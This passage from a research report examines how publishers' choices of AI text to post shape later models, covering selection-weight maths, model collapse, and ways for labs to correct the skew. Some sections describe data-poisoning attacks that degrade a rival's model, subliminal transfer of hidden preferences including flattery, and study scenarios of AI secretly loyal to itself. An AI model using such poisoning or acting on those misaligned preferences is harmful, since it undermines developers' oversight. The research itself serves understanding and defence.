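| None | 36% | 74% | 100% |

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contain AI text. If filters kept human and AI text equally often, that would put today's web near the first row. Even in that row, promotional text ends up more than twice as common as in the human text. Halving the amount of human text a developer uses can more than double the excess of promotional text.

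Ferbach and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. Even when every round includes human data, the average reward ends up above its level in the human data, so mixing doesn't remove the bias. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the human data, but only if the selected AI outputs make up less than 1/K of the corpus, where K is the number of options in each choice. That means less than a quarter for people choosing among four pictures, and less than a tenth for the shop owner with ten drafts. Above those levels the proof gives no limit, though the model might still stay close to the human data.

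In the CIFAR-10 test that mixed in real photographs, about a third of the training data was AI output that had been through selection. The ten classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the classifier's average confidence rose at first and then levelled off.

### Many publishers with different preferences

The web has many publishers, and each has its own weights. The overall weight of an output is the average of their weights, with each publisher counted in proportion to how much text they generate:

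w(x) = v₁w₁(x) + v₂w₂(x) + …

Here v₁ is the first publisher's share of all model output and w₁(x) is that publisher's own selection weight.

Suppose one network posts 290,000 articles, about as many as the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites that share an advertising account posted, and 36% of them are promotional. Another 5,000 hobbyists post 20 articles each, 5% of them promotional. If all the articles are equally long and the filters treat them alike, 28% of the combined text is promotional. If each publisher were weighted equally, the figure would be about 5%.

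Software can also give a small group's tastes a large weight. Ferbach and colleagues describe LAION-Aesthetics, a set of image collections that a program selected by predicting how appealing people would find each image. The program learned from ratings in another dataset, whose documentation warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated, rich countries. Their tastes then affected the selection of far more images than they could have rated themselves.

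Publishers' weights add up, so one publisher's decision to reject an output can't cancel another's decision to post it. Suppose two publishers generate equal amounts, and one posts a certain kind of article nine times as often as average while the other never posts it. That kind of article is still 4.5 times as common among posted outputs as among generated ones. The steps within w(x) multiply, however, so a data filter that rejects this kind of article removes it from the data no matter who posted it.

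Competing preferences can prevent the model from narrowing to a single kind of output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a process in which each selection follows one of two preferences at random. Suppose 60% of selections favour calm tutorials and 40% favour dramatic stories. Even if only 1% of the model's outputs were dramatic, someone who wanted drama would find one by looking through enough of them, so dramatic stories would still make up about 40% of the next round's training data.

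This works under three main conditions. The first model must already produce both kinds of output, the two sets of favourites must not overlap, and neither preference may give much reward to the other's favourites. The paper calls this misplaced reward leakage. A leakage of 0.1 means that a preference boosts the other side's favourites at most a tenth as much as its own.

If one preference guides 30% of selections and leakage is 0.1 in both directions, the content it favours settles at between 22% and 33% of the output. With no leakage, it would settle at exactly 30%. If the preference guided less than 10% of selections, the proof would no longer guarantee that this content remains in the output.

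Tests on CIFAR-10 gave a harsher result for minorities. The paper reports how varied the final images were as an entropy, which converts into the number of equally common classes that would be just as varied:

| Preferences that guided selection | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, split 30/70 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 40/60 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 3.0 |
| Five, in equal shares | 5.4 |

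With a 30/70 split, the model ended up with practically one class. The theory assumes a very large number of candidates and perfect training. The experiment had neither, which may be why the minority preference did not keep its share.

Preferences that lie close together also merge. In a simpler simulation with points on a plane, the model kept two separate clusters when the two preferred points were far apart, but settled on a compromise when they were close. This suggests that recipes and computer code will both survive on the web, because their publishers want very different things. Affiliate sites, clinics and software firms seem to want a similar confident tone, so their differences would do less to preserve variety of tone. Nobody has tested either prediction on web text.

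In *The Alignment Game*, the same team (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) considers a model's owner who selects its training data and a public that then decides which of its outputs to share. If some outputs are top favourites of both, only those survive in the long run. Otherwise, the model ends up with the owner's favourites, and the public's taste affects only which of them remain.

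In a small test with the language model GPT-2, the owner preferred shorter replies than the public, and the average length settled at about four words, the upper end of the owner's range. The owner seems to have an advantage because the owner's selections train the next model directly, while the public's only join the pool of available data. The order of the steps makes no difference in the simple product w(x).

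### Hostile selection

Some people choose outputs to make a model worse. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that hires people to choose bad outputs on a competitor's image service, knowing that the competitor will train on those choices. They extend the model of Ferbach and colleagues by assuming that a fraction of the people choosing outputs are hostile in this way.

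The average reward still rises if hostile users tend to favour the same model outputs that other people like. If the two groups' preferences are negatively correlated, the average reward can fluctuate or fall.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users ranked ten classes of image, with aeroplanes first. Each image scored from 1 to 10, so a model that produced all classes equally would average 5.5. After one round of honest selection, the average was 6.4. When attackers reversed a carefully chosen 20% of the comparisons between images, the average was between 5.5 and 5.7, so the attack removed most of the gain.

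Over further rounds of a targeted attack, the model produced mainly the least popular classes. Reversing 20% of comparisons at random did much less damage. Mixing in real photographs brought the classes back towards their original proportions, but not towards what the users wanted. The 20% is a share of comparisons between images, so it is of little use for estimating how many hostile web pages would have a similar effect.

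The correlation can differ from one trait to another. A propagandist who posts fluent, false articles shares most publishers' preference for fluency but has the opposite preference on accuracy. Those articles could therefore make a model more fluent but less accurate.

### Prompts and topics

Publishers also decide what to ask for, and this may matter more than which answer they keep. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's health articles are alarming when the publisher uses a neutral prompt, and 90% are when the publisher demands fear and shock, as the AutoBait advertising network did in its prompts. To reach 90% with the neutral prompt, a publisher would have to generate 45 drafts of each article and post an alarming one whenever possible. Rewriting the prompt achieves the same rate with one draft per article.

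The weight w(x) includes this effect because it compares the corpus with everything the model writes for its users. Alarming articles are rare in that total but common among the outputs that publishers post, so their weight is high even if AutoBait's operators never rejected a draft. Because the published pages leave out the prompt, a future model may also write in an alarming style for people who didn't ask for it.

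*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows experimentally that choosing inputs can change a model in ways that choosing outputs doesn't. When a small model solved maths problems and kept the answer with the highest probability for each one, its answers didn't improve. When the language model Llama-2 summarised a large set of news articles and kept the article-and-summary pairs that were most predictable to it, a model trained on those pairs wrote better summaries than the original. The researchers attribute the gain to the change in which articles the model trained on. The two tasks are very different, so this is only indirect evidence about publishers' prompts.

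### Where the assumptions break down

The formulas assume that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. Real models have limited size and training time, and they generalise from their data. If a model can't match the selected text exactly, ordinary training and reward training may produce different results, because they measure the mismatch in opposite directions. Ordinary training mainly penalises a model for missing things that are in the data, while reward training mainly penalises it for writing things that the target rarely contains. Later tuning can also undo the effects of pretraining, as it did for much of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted.

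The theory also keeps preferences fixed, although publishers react to what is already online. A promotional page may stand out when one page in ten is promotional, but not when most are. If the fivefold advantage disappeared by the time promotional text made up half of what people publish, the promotional share would level off soon after that point, even without any human text. Search engines and platforms can also change their rules. Preferences might also shift the other way if readers come to expect the style they see most often. *The Alignment Game* leaves this possibility for future research.

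Finally, the theory describes one model that trains on its own output, but a real corpus contains text from many companies' models. Traits that most models share, such as cheerfulness, could build up much as the theory predicts, but text from other models would dilute a trait found in only one. Old pages also stay online, so each round's training data includes text from earlier rounds. The jump from 10% to 36% in the promotional example would therefore take longer than the time between two model releases.

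These differences affect the speed and size of the change more than its direction. If the AI text in a corpus has more of some trait than the text it replaces, training on that corpus should push a new model towards that trait, unless other data or later tuning counteracts this.

### When selection improves a model

The same mathematics can help a developer if people mostly publish correct outputs. In the earlier coding example, tests made correct changes five times as likely as faulty ones to appear online, the same advantage that promotional text had above. After the first round, 83% of the published code was correct, and a second round would raise this to 96% if the tests again caught 80% of the faults. But if the tests always miss the same kinds of fault, only those faults remain after the first round, and the share stays at 83%.

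Feng and colleagues tested how well a model could check its own answers. They had trained it on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices, but the model couldn't reliably identify which. The candidate it ranked as most likely was that accurate for only 19% of matrices.

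The team then generated up to 10 million answers and trained new models on them. A model trained on unchecked answers was worse than the one that had produced them. When a program kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

Checking doesn't have to be perfect. For a simplified task with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that training succeeds as long as correct answers outnumber wrong ones among those kept:

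(1 − e) × a > e × b

Here e is the generator's error rate, a is the chance that the checker keeps a correct answer, and b is the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Suppose the generator is wrong 60% of the time, and the checker keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker keeps 36 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so training works even though most of the original answers were wrong.

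A model that writes better text isn't always better at judging other models' text. In the summarisation test, a Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on the Llama-2 summaries it selected worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on the one-eighth of the Llama-2 summaries that best matched professional ones worked far better, and the resulting model beat one trained on the full set of professional summaries.

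The checker's mistakes limit the improvement in the long run. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for a simple statistical model, repeated training on checked data converges to the checker's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the end result. With a slightly biased checker, the model may therefore improve for several rounds and then stop improving or get worse.

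They also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a checker trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic 10% of the model's pictures for the next round of training. The pictures became almost as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 digits, while training without a checker made them much worse. Checkers trained on fewer real digits gave smaller gains, and in some cases the pictures got worse.

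Stricter checking can also increase a model's error. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a checker that has the right answer and accepts anything within a set distance of it. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, reducing that distance lowered the error at first but then raised it, partly because too few examples passed. A strict checker may also accept mainly the cases that the old model already handles well, which leaves little to learn. Some randomness in the generated answers helped, because it produced correct answers that the old model would otherwise have missed.

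Most web publishers have no equivalent of a test suite or an answer key, and many lose little when a page is wrong. If publishers post a true claim and a false one equally often, and crawlers and filters keep both at the same rate, log w(x) is the same for both, so selection does not shift the next model toward the true one.

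## What published AI output has done to later models

Researchers have trained many models on the output of other models, but they usually generated that output themselves. Their experiments can show what a certain kind of text does to a model because they keep everything else the same. The effect of real publishers' pages on commercial models is much harder to establish. The evidence consists of odd behaviour in released models and developers' remarks about their own data, and both usually have more than one possible explanation.

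### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety when models train repeatedly on model output. The idea became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues.

Chance alone can cause this loss. Suppose one sentence in a corpus of 1,000 mentions a rare bird. A model learns the corpus perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, and the next model trains only on those. There is a 37% chance that none of the new sentences mentions the bird, in which case no later model can learn about it. After five such rounds, the chance that the bird has disappeared is 73%.

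Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that keeping the original human data prevents collapse. In the example, the sentence about the bird would stay in the corpus no matter how many sentences the models added. Developers who keep old web pages are closer to this situation than to the one in which each model's output replaces all the earlier data.

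According to a later theoretical paper, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), collapse also depends on how good the first model was and how much real data remains, and keeping all the old data doesn't always prevent it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data.

Recent papers seem to disagree about how much human data is enough. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a relatively small amount stabilises training even when synthetic data is abundant. The analysis assumes that each model matches its training data exactly. If a fraction α of the data is human, any difference between the model and human writing then shrinks in every round:

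next difference = (1 − α) × current difference

With 10% human text, about 35% of an initial distortion is left after ten rounds.

Real models also make new errors in each round. If every round adds an error of size e in the same direction, the total levels off at e/α, where α is the share of human data. The total is therefore 2e with half human data but 10e with 10%. This may be why *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a less reassuring result. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, drifted further and further from the original data when it received only 10% fresh data per round.

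A steady preference among publishers would push later models in one direction, whereas random errors partly cancel out. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 finding that biased selection can speed up model collapse. That fits an experiment by Ferbach and colleagues in which a simulated chooser's preference for aeroplanes eliminated nine other classes of picture.

### How human text changes the outcome

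Kovač, Perez and colleagues (*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, 2025) tested whether the kind of human text used matters when models train on earlier models' output. They gave a small language model extra training on human texts from Twitter, Reddit or Wikipedia, had it write new texts, and added those to a pool along with fresh human texts. They then trained another model on a sample from the pool, and repeated the process for 20 generations.

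With one collection of tweets, almost nothing changed when AI wrote one in 16 of the texts added in each round. Quality and variety fell when it wrote one in eight, and fell further at one in four. Above about half, adding more AI text made little further difference. The closest comparable figure for the web is the AI share of new pages, which Bestvater and colleagues estimate at 35% and Graphite, counting only articles, at 50%.

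Results differed for other collections. One set of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, while another set and a collection of US senators' tweets lost little of either. To find out why, the team split four collections into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran the process twice on each cluster, with a different amount of AI text each time.

Losses tended to be smaller when the human texts were of higher quality or more varied in meaning, and larger when they were more varied in wording. If this also holds for web pages, human-written search marketing may offer little protection, because it often rewords the same few points. But these are correlations between clusters, which may also differ in other ways.

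The effects stayed mostly within one kind of site. When models were trained on Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter together, 18 of the 21 significant effects linked human text from one source to AI output in the style of the same source. A large number of promotional product pages might therefore change how a model describes products but hardly affect how it writes an encyclopedia entry.

The models also shifted the political leaning of their training data. After repeated training on senators' tweets, they produced more neutral tweets and fewer extreme ones on both sides. The average could still move unexpectedly. Training on a moderately left-wing collection led to output further to the left, and training on a moderately right-wing one also led to left-leaning output.

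Nobody selected among the outputs in these experiments, so the results show how models drift without selection. All the models had fewer than two billion parameters, and each generation started from a pretrained base model rather than from scratch.

### Pretraining with and without AI pages

A more direct approach is to train on real web pages and remove those that look AI-written. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo trained models on three versions of FineWeb: one that included AI text, one without the text a detector flagged, and one without some of the human text. AI text seemed to make the models less capable, and a model trained on a smaller amount of human text did better.

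Hugging Face, which created FineWeb, studied the corpus in 2024 and found no harm from the AI text already on the web. The web had much less AI text then, so both results could be right.

Removing flagged pages also changes the mix of subjects and formats, so Barbaro and colleagues' filter may have helped partly because it removed affiliate guides and plumbers' pages, whether people or AI wrote them.

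AI text can also make training more efficient. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, models with large training budgets learned five to ten times faster when a third of their data was web text that another model had rephrased. Training only on AI-generated textbooks gave notably worse results in many subjects. The effect therefore depends on the kind of AI text as well as the amount. But developers produced these texts to train models, unlike the AI text that publishers put online to attract customers or win arguments.

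None of these results concerns tone or values. A model could become more promotional without losing a point on a maths test.

### Text about how AI systems behave

The clearest evidence that pretraining text can change a model's values comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). An AI system is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend. The study tested whether training models on text about misbehaving AI makes them more likely to misbehave.

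Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked every model 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model designs its successor and chooses whether the successor will share the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the current model.

For 2,671 of the questions, the team had other language models write documents in which an AI faces a similar situation. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one version the AI behaves well, and in the other it behaves badly. Each set made up about 1% of the training data of one model. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer:

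| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI scored about 50% on the questions those stories covered, the same as choosing at random, so it had no clear leaning. Its score on other questions didn't change. The stories of well-behaved AI had a far larger effect, which also spread to questions they didn't cover. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of these stories the AI considers the harmful option before rejecting it, so the model learns about the danger as well as the right choice.

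The difference remained after instruction tuning and further training on preferred answers. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

After this later training, the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI was better aligned than the ordinary one. Tuning reversed the effect of the stories, whereas it only weakened the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A finished chatbot's values don't reliably show what was in its pretraining data.

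Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and developers rather than publishers control that timing.

These results reflect what people write about AI more than what they publish with it. The web text came mainly from the DCLM corpus, whose source pages date from before 2023 and probably contain little AI-generated text, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Human writing therefore accounts for most of the gap between the first two rows of the table.

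AI generated the added stories, but the researchers decided what happened in them and used about 2,800 for each question. People who post AI-generated stories about scheming machines also choose their subject, though they probably post far fewer stories. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, and two-option questions are a simple test of how an AI system would act.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

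A model can also pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains how they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained only on these numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

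In their experiments, this worked mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. Training the teacher to prefer cats changes its parameters, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a copy of the original model is trained on those numbers, its parameters move in a similar direction, including the ones that affect its preference for cats. In a model with a different starting point, training on the same numbers would change different parameters.

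Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. They used variants of Pythia, a family of small open models, and measured how much more likely each student became to name the teacher's favourite animal. They compared the students with controls that had trained on an ordinary model's numbers:

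| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Results conflict on whether a preference can pass between unrelated models through training data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. Another copy of Qwen trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model trained on them named cats in only a few percent, up from none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo model to Qwen. For example, Qwen named dogs in 10.1%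 of answers before training on OLMo's numbers and 5.2% after.

Web pages contain ordinary language, and preferences seem to pass between unrelated models more easily through language than through numbers, according to studies that *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites. But the students in these experiments trained on one teacher's output, while a web corpus mixes text from many models and people. A new commercial model also usually starts from fresh random parameters, so even a model trained on published text from its own company's chatbot is closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

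*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's parameters, as pretraining does, so the link to LoRA doesn't rule out the effect in models pretrained on web text.

In some cases the hidden signal is simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. A slight imbalance in how often harmless items appear can therefore be enough to carry a preference. Publishers who check their pages for mistakes or bad taste would have no reason to notice such an imbalance.

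### Choosing without writing

A model can pass on a preference by selecting data, even if it creates none of that data. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) began with 8,000 photographs that people had captioned. They excluded photographs that showed owls and captions that mentioned them. They made eight versions of each photograph, varying the cropping, colour and brightness slightly. Models with a preference for owls then chose the version of each photograph that made its caption most likely.

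The researchers trained a new model on the chosen photos and their original captions, then asked it questions about animals without showing it any pictures. For Qwen3-VL, one of the four models tested, owls made up 39.1% of the answers, compared with 28.6% when models without a favourite animal had chosen the photos. For the other three, the increase was between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points.

Which photos the selectors chose seems to matter, not just that the photos differ. The team also changed the same number of photos at random, and in 235 of 240 comparisons the models trained on those photos showed a weaker preference for owls than the model trained on the owl-lovers' choices. However, the selectors and the new models started from the same base model, as in most successful experiments on subliminal learning.

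Selection can also affect unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a collection of 740,000 examples, each with a question, a better answer and a worse answer. To find examples that would make a model flatter its users, the researchers gave each one a score:

score = preference for the better answer when told to flatter − usual preference for the better answer

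Here a preference is the difference between the log probabilities a small language model gives the two answers. The researchers picked 25,000 examples, about one in 30, and trained several other models on them. All of them became more inclined to flatter than models trained on a random selection. Choosing examples for misaligned behaviour worked the same way.

Publishers choose pages for visible qualities, such as a good headline, rather than by calculating scores like this. The experiments more closely resemble data filters, which are often models. Still, the experiments show that a trait can spread when someone selects from existing items, even if nobody writes anything new to promote it.

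### AI images and plastic textures

Some developers of image models have noticed problems with AI output in their training data. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, collected 1.2 billion images for a generator with six billion parameters. Its *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) says even a small fraction of AI images could give the model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The model learned faster at first but then had trouble becoming more realistic.

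The team built a detector and removed the AI images it found. In the final stage of training, the team also used an AI-image detector to reward the model for pictures with realistic textures. This may make the model's pictures harder for detectors to recognise, and so harder for later developers to remove.

The finding is unusually relevant because it comes from a company's own experiments on a large model. But the report covers it in only a sentence or two, and doesn't specify how small the fraction was or compare models trained with and without the AI images.

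It also doesn't show that publishers' taste caused the texture. Users who enlarge the glossiest of four pictures would make glossy images more common online, but so would users who post whatever a generator with a glossy default style gives them. Images may not even need to be AI-generated to have this kind of effect. People drew much of the world's illustration, cartoons and anime, and the team limited such art to about 0.5% of the images in the first stage of training because too much of it taught the model simplified visual patterns and made its photographs less realistic.

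Meituan hand-picked some generated images for fine-tuning. Its report also describes adding others in the middle stage to cover rare subjects, although another passage rules out AI images at that stage. The team's concern seems to have been AI images that arrived unchecked with the web data.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Chatbots sometimes give the wrong name when users ask who they are. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT.

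Published AI text may be one reason some later models call themselves ChatGPT. People have posted many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself by that name. These conversations are a tiny part of any corpus, but if AI assistants call themselves ChatGPT in most of the passages where they give their name, a model trained on those passages will usually do the same.

DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3. In material accompanying its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the company wrote that it had trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not added such answers on purpose.

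The rival explanation is distillation, in which a developer deliberately trains on answers collected from another model. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Both companies have a stake in whether this is believed, and outsiders can't check the claim without the training data.

A wrong name is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because it is expected under both. A model could also call itself ChatGPT without having trained on any AI-generated text, because people have written so much about ChatGPT that it is the most likely name for an AI assistant. Companies normally teach a chatbot its own name during instruction tuning, so the mistake also shows that this training was incomplete.

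Even if web pages are the cause, the mistake is weak evidence of what most publishers prefer. A business that posts an AI-written article has good reason to delete a sentence that identifies the author as ChatGPT. Such sentences get published when people want to show the conversation itself, or when nobody reads the page before it goes online.

### The missing comparison

No public study appears to have isolated the effect of publishers' selection on a large language model. Barbaro and colleagues came closest to real conditions, but they compared published AI text with human text, so their result combines the effects of AI authorship, subject matter and selection. In experiments that did isolate selection, software did the choosing, usually on a small scale.

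Researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models to isolate the effect of people selecting which AI text to publish. One would train on published AI text, and the other on a random sample of everything the same chatbots had written over the same period. A difference between the two models would point to this selection rather than the chatbots' default style.

Anyone can collect published AI text, but most unpublished output is in private conversations that only the chatbots' operators can sample. Outside researchers could generate a substitute by prompting the same chatbots. But they would have to guess what publishers had asked for, and the choice of prompt is part of the selection.

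## How labs can measure and correct the skew

Published AI text differs from human writing partly because chatbots have their own style and partly because publishers choose what to post. A lab that wants to correct the skew needs to separate these causes.

The style exists before any publisher gets involved. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave the same opening passages to base models and their instruction-tuned versions, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured how closely each continuation matched the wording of public text from before 2023. The instruction-tuned models matched it less closely than the base models did.

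Suppose 5% of human product descriptions gush, compared with 10% of a chatbot's descriptions and 30% of the chatbot descriptions that shop owners publish. Published AI descriptions then gush six times as often as human ones:

30% / 5% = (10% / 5%) × (30% / 10%) = 2 × 3

The chatbot's style contributes a factor of two to the skew, and the site owners' choices about what to publish contribute a factor of three. Comparing AI pages with human pages shows only the combined factor of six. To measure the owners' share, a lab also needs chatbot outputs that nobody selected for publication.

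Medical researchers have a similar problem because journals prefer to publish successful trials. Trial registries help by also listing trials whose results never appeared in a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests measuring the gap between published and actual success rates in several medical fields, then testing whether language models make bigger errors where the gap is wider. A chatbot company's records could serve as the registry for AI text.

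### Estimating the selection weight

Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, compare two collections of data by training a classifier to tell them apart. They used the method to bring a model's output closer to real data. Using it to study publishers is a proposal, and might work like this:

1. Collect web pages that a particular chatbot wrote over six months.
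2. Draw a random sample of everything the chatbot wrote in that period, published or not.
3. Match the two groups by prompt where possible, and otherwise by subject, format, language and length.
4. Clean both groups with the same software, so that leftover menus don't give the published pages away.
5. Train a classifier to estimate the probability c that a text comes from the published group, and check its estimates on new texts.
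6. Convert each probability into a ratio.

The conversion uses the odds, c/(1 − c):

w(x)/Z = c/(1 − c) × (number of unselected texts / number of published texts)

As before, w(x) is the selection weight and Z is its average over everything in the comparison. When the samples are the same size, the last factor is 1, so a probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4.

For example, suppose 400 of 10,000 published texts are gushing, compared with 100 of 10,000 unselected ones. Gushing is then four times as common in the published group, and a gushing text from the combined sample has an 80% chance (400/500) of coming from that group. To undo the selection, the lab would give each gushing published text a training weight of one quarter, so that the 400 count as much as 100.

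A lab can match published texts to chatbot outputs by prompt or only by subject. Matching by prompt measures only how publishers choose among answers. The operators of the AutoBait advertising network demanded fear and shock in their prompts, so this comparison might find almost no selection even though their articles were unusually alarming. Matching only by subject would include the effect of the prompts. If alarming articles were 18 times as common among published health articles as among all the chatbot's health articles, but only 1.2 times as common as among all its answers to the same prompts, the prompts would account for a factor of 15.

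Outside researchers rarely know the prompts, but they could adapt a method He and Govindan used to make test websites. The pair had a model describe an existing page, then write a new page from the description alone. Researchers could generate several new versions of each published AI page and treat them as unselected. The descriptions would have to be neutral, because a description such as "a frightening article about moles" would already reflect the publisher's choice.

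A lab could test the whole method on a selection it made itself. For example, it could take 100,000 unselected outputs, "publish" the gushing ones at five times the rate of the others, and check whether the classifier recovers the factor of five.

### When the weights are unreliable

Small errors in the classifier's probabilities can produce large errors in the weights. A text with c = 0.02 gets a training weight of 49, and one with c = 0.01 gets 99. Grover and colleagues warn that generated images often have telltale flaws that make a classifier overconfident. On web pages, a leftover cookie notice could have the same effect.

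A few large weights can also make a corpus behave like a much smaller one. Statisticians estimate its effective size as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 900 pages in a 1,000-page corpus have a weight of 1 and the other 100 have a weight of 49, the effective size is about 140 pages.

Grover and colleagues describe two ways to make the results more stable, both of which leave some of the skew in place. Flattening raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1/2, a weight of 49 becomes 7 and a weight of 1/4 becomes 1/2. Clipping limits how extreme a weight can get. Grover and colleagues set only a minimum, but a lab would probably also want a maximum.

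Weighting can't restore outputs that nobody published. If every shop owner deleted the chatbot's cautious descriptions, the lab would have to add some from its own records or find cautious descriptions written by people.

### What a chatbot company can see

Chatbot companies such as OpenAI and Google can measure selection without a classifier by searching the web for copies of a random sample of their models' outputs.

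A company might sample a million product descriptions, 100,000 of them gushing, and look for them in the next few web crawls. If it finds 500 of the gushing ones and 900 of the other 900,000, the rates are 0.5% and 0.1%, so a gushing description is five times as likely to appear online. Searching for long identical passages would miss reworded copies. Searching by meaning would find more of them but also produce false matches, because many descriptions of a mug mean the same thing.

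Privacy is the main obstacle, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. A company could limit the study to users who agree to it, have software make the comparison, and keep only the totals. But users who agree may publish different things from those who refuse. Contracts with business customers can also restrict what a company stores, so its records might not include some of the heaviest publishers.

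A company's records also cover only its own models. Google can't look up what ChatGPT wrote, and nobody has complete records for open models that people run on their own computers.

Editing makes the result even less clear. If an editor cuts a gushing sentence from a draft, the published version looks as if the editor had chosen a calmer draft. The effect on the next model may be much the same, but the lab would overestimate how much publishers choose among outputs.

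### Testing the effect by training models

A selection weight shows how published text differs from the chatbot's other output, but not how much that difference changes a later model. To find out, a laboratory could train small models on published and unselected AI text, as suggested earlier, and add a third model trained on human pages. All three corpora would be the same size, with the same human text in most of each:

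| Model | Rest of its training data |
|---|---|
| A | Published AI pages |
| B | Unselected AI outputs on the same subjects |
| C | More human pages on the same subjects |

A difference between A and B would show the effect of publishers' choices, and a difference between B and C would show the effect of the chatbot's style.

Model C matters because human text can also cause problems. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) fine-tuned models on posts from Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. The models became less factual and showed more emergent misalignment, meaning they behaved badly in situations unrelated to the training text. Training on the same amount of text from Reddit had similar effects, so AI authorship was not clearly the cause.

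The laboratory could compare three features of the models' writing:

- **Tone.** Each model completes thousands of neutral openings, such as "this mug is", and a classifier counts the gushing answers.
- **Claims.** Each model answers factual questions, including some that AI pages often get wrong.
- **Variety.** Software measures how similar a model's different completions of the same opening are.

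With 2,000 completions per model, a lab could just detect the difference between a model that gushes in 10% of them and one that gushes in 12%. That difference could still come from the random starting parameters rather than the data, so the lab needs to do several training runs on each corpus. It should also repeat the measurements after instruction tuning, which can remove much of what a model picks up in pretraining.

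Results from small models may not apply to large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that filtering matters less as computing power increases. By its projections, though, it could take up to about 10³⁰ calculations before training on unfiltered Common Crawl beats training with any of the filters tested. According to the paper, filtering will probably remain important when computing power is limited. The text used in its experiments dates from before 2023, so the results provide little evidence about AI-generated pages.

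### Comparing the corrections

Laboratories can correct the skew in several ways, and most of these address only part of it:

| Correction | What it reduces | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
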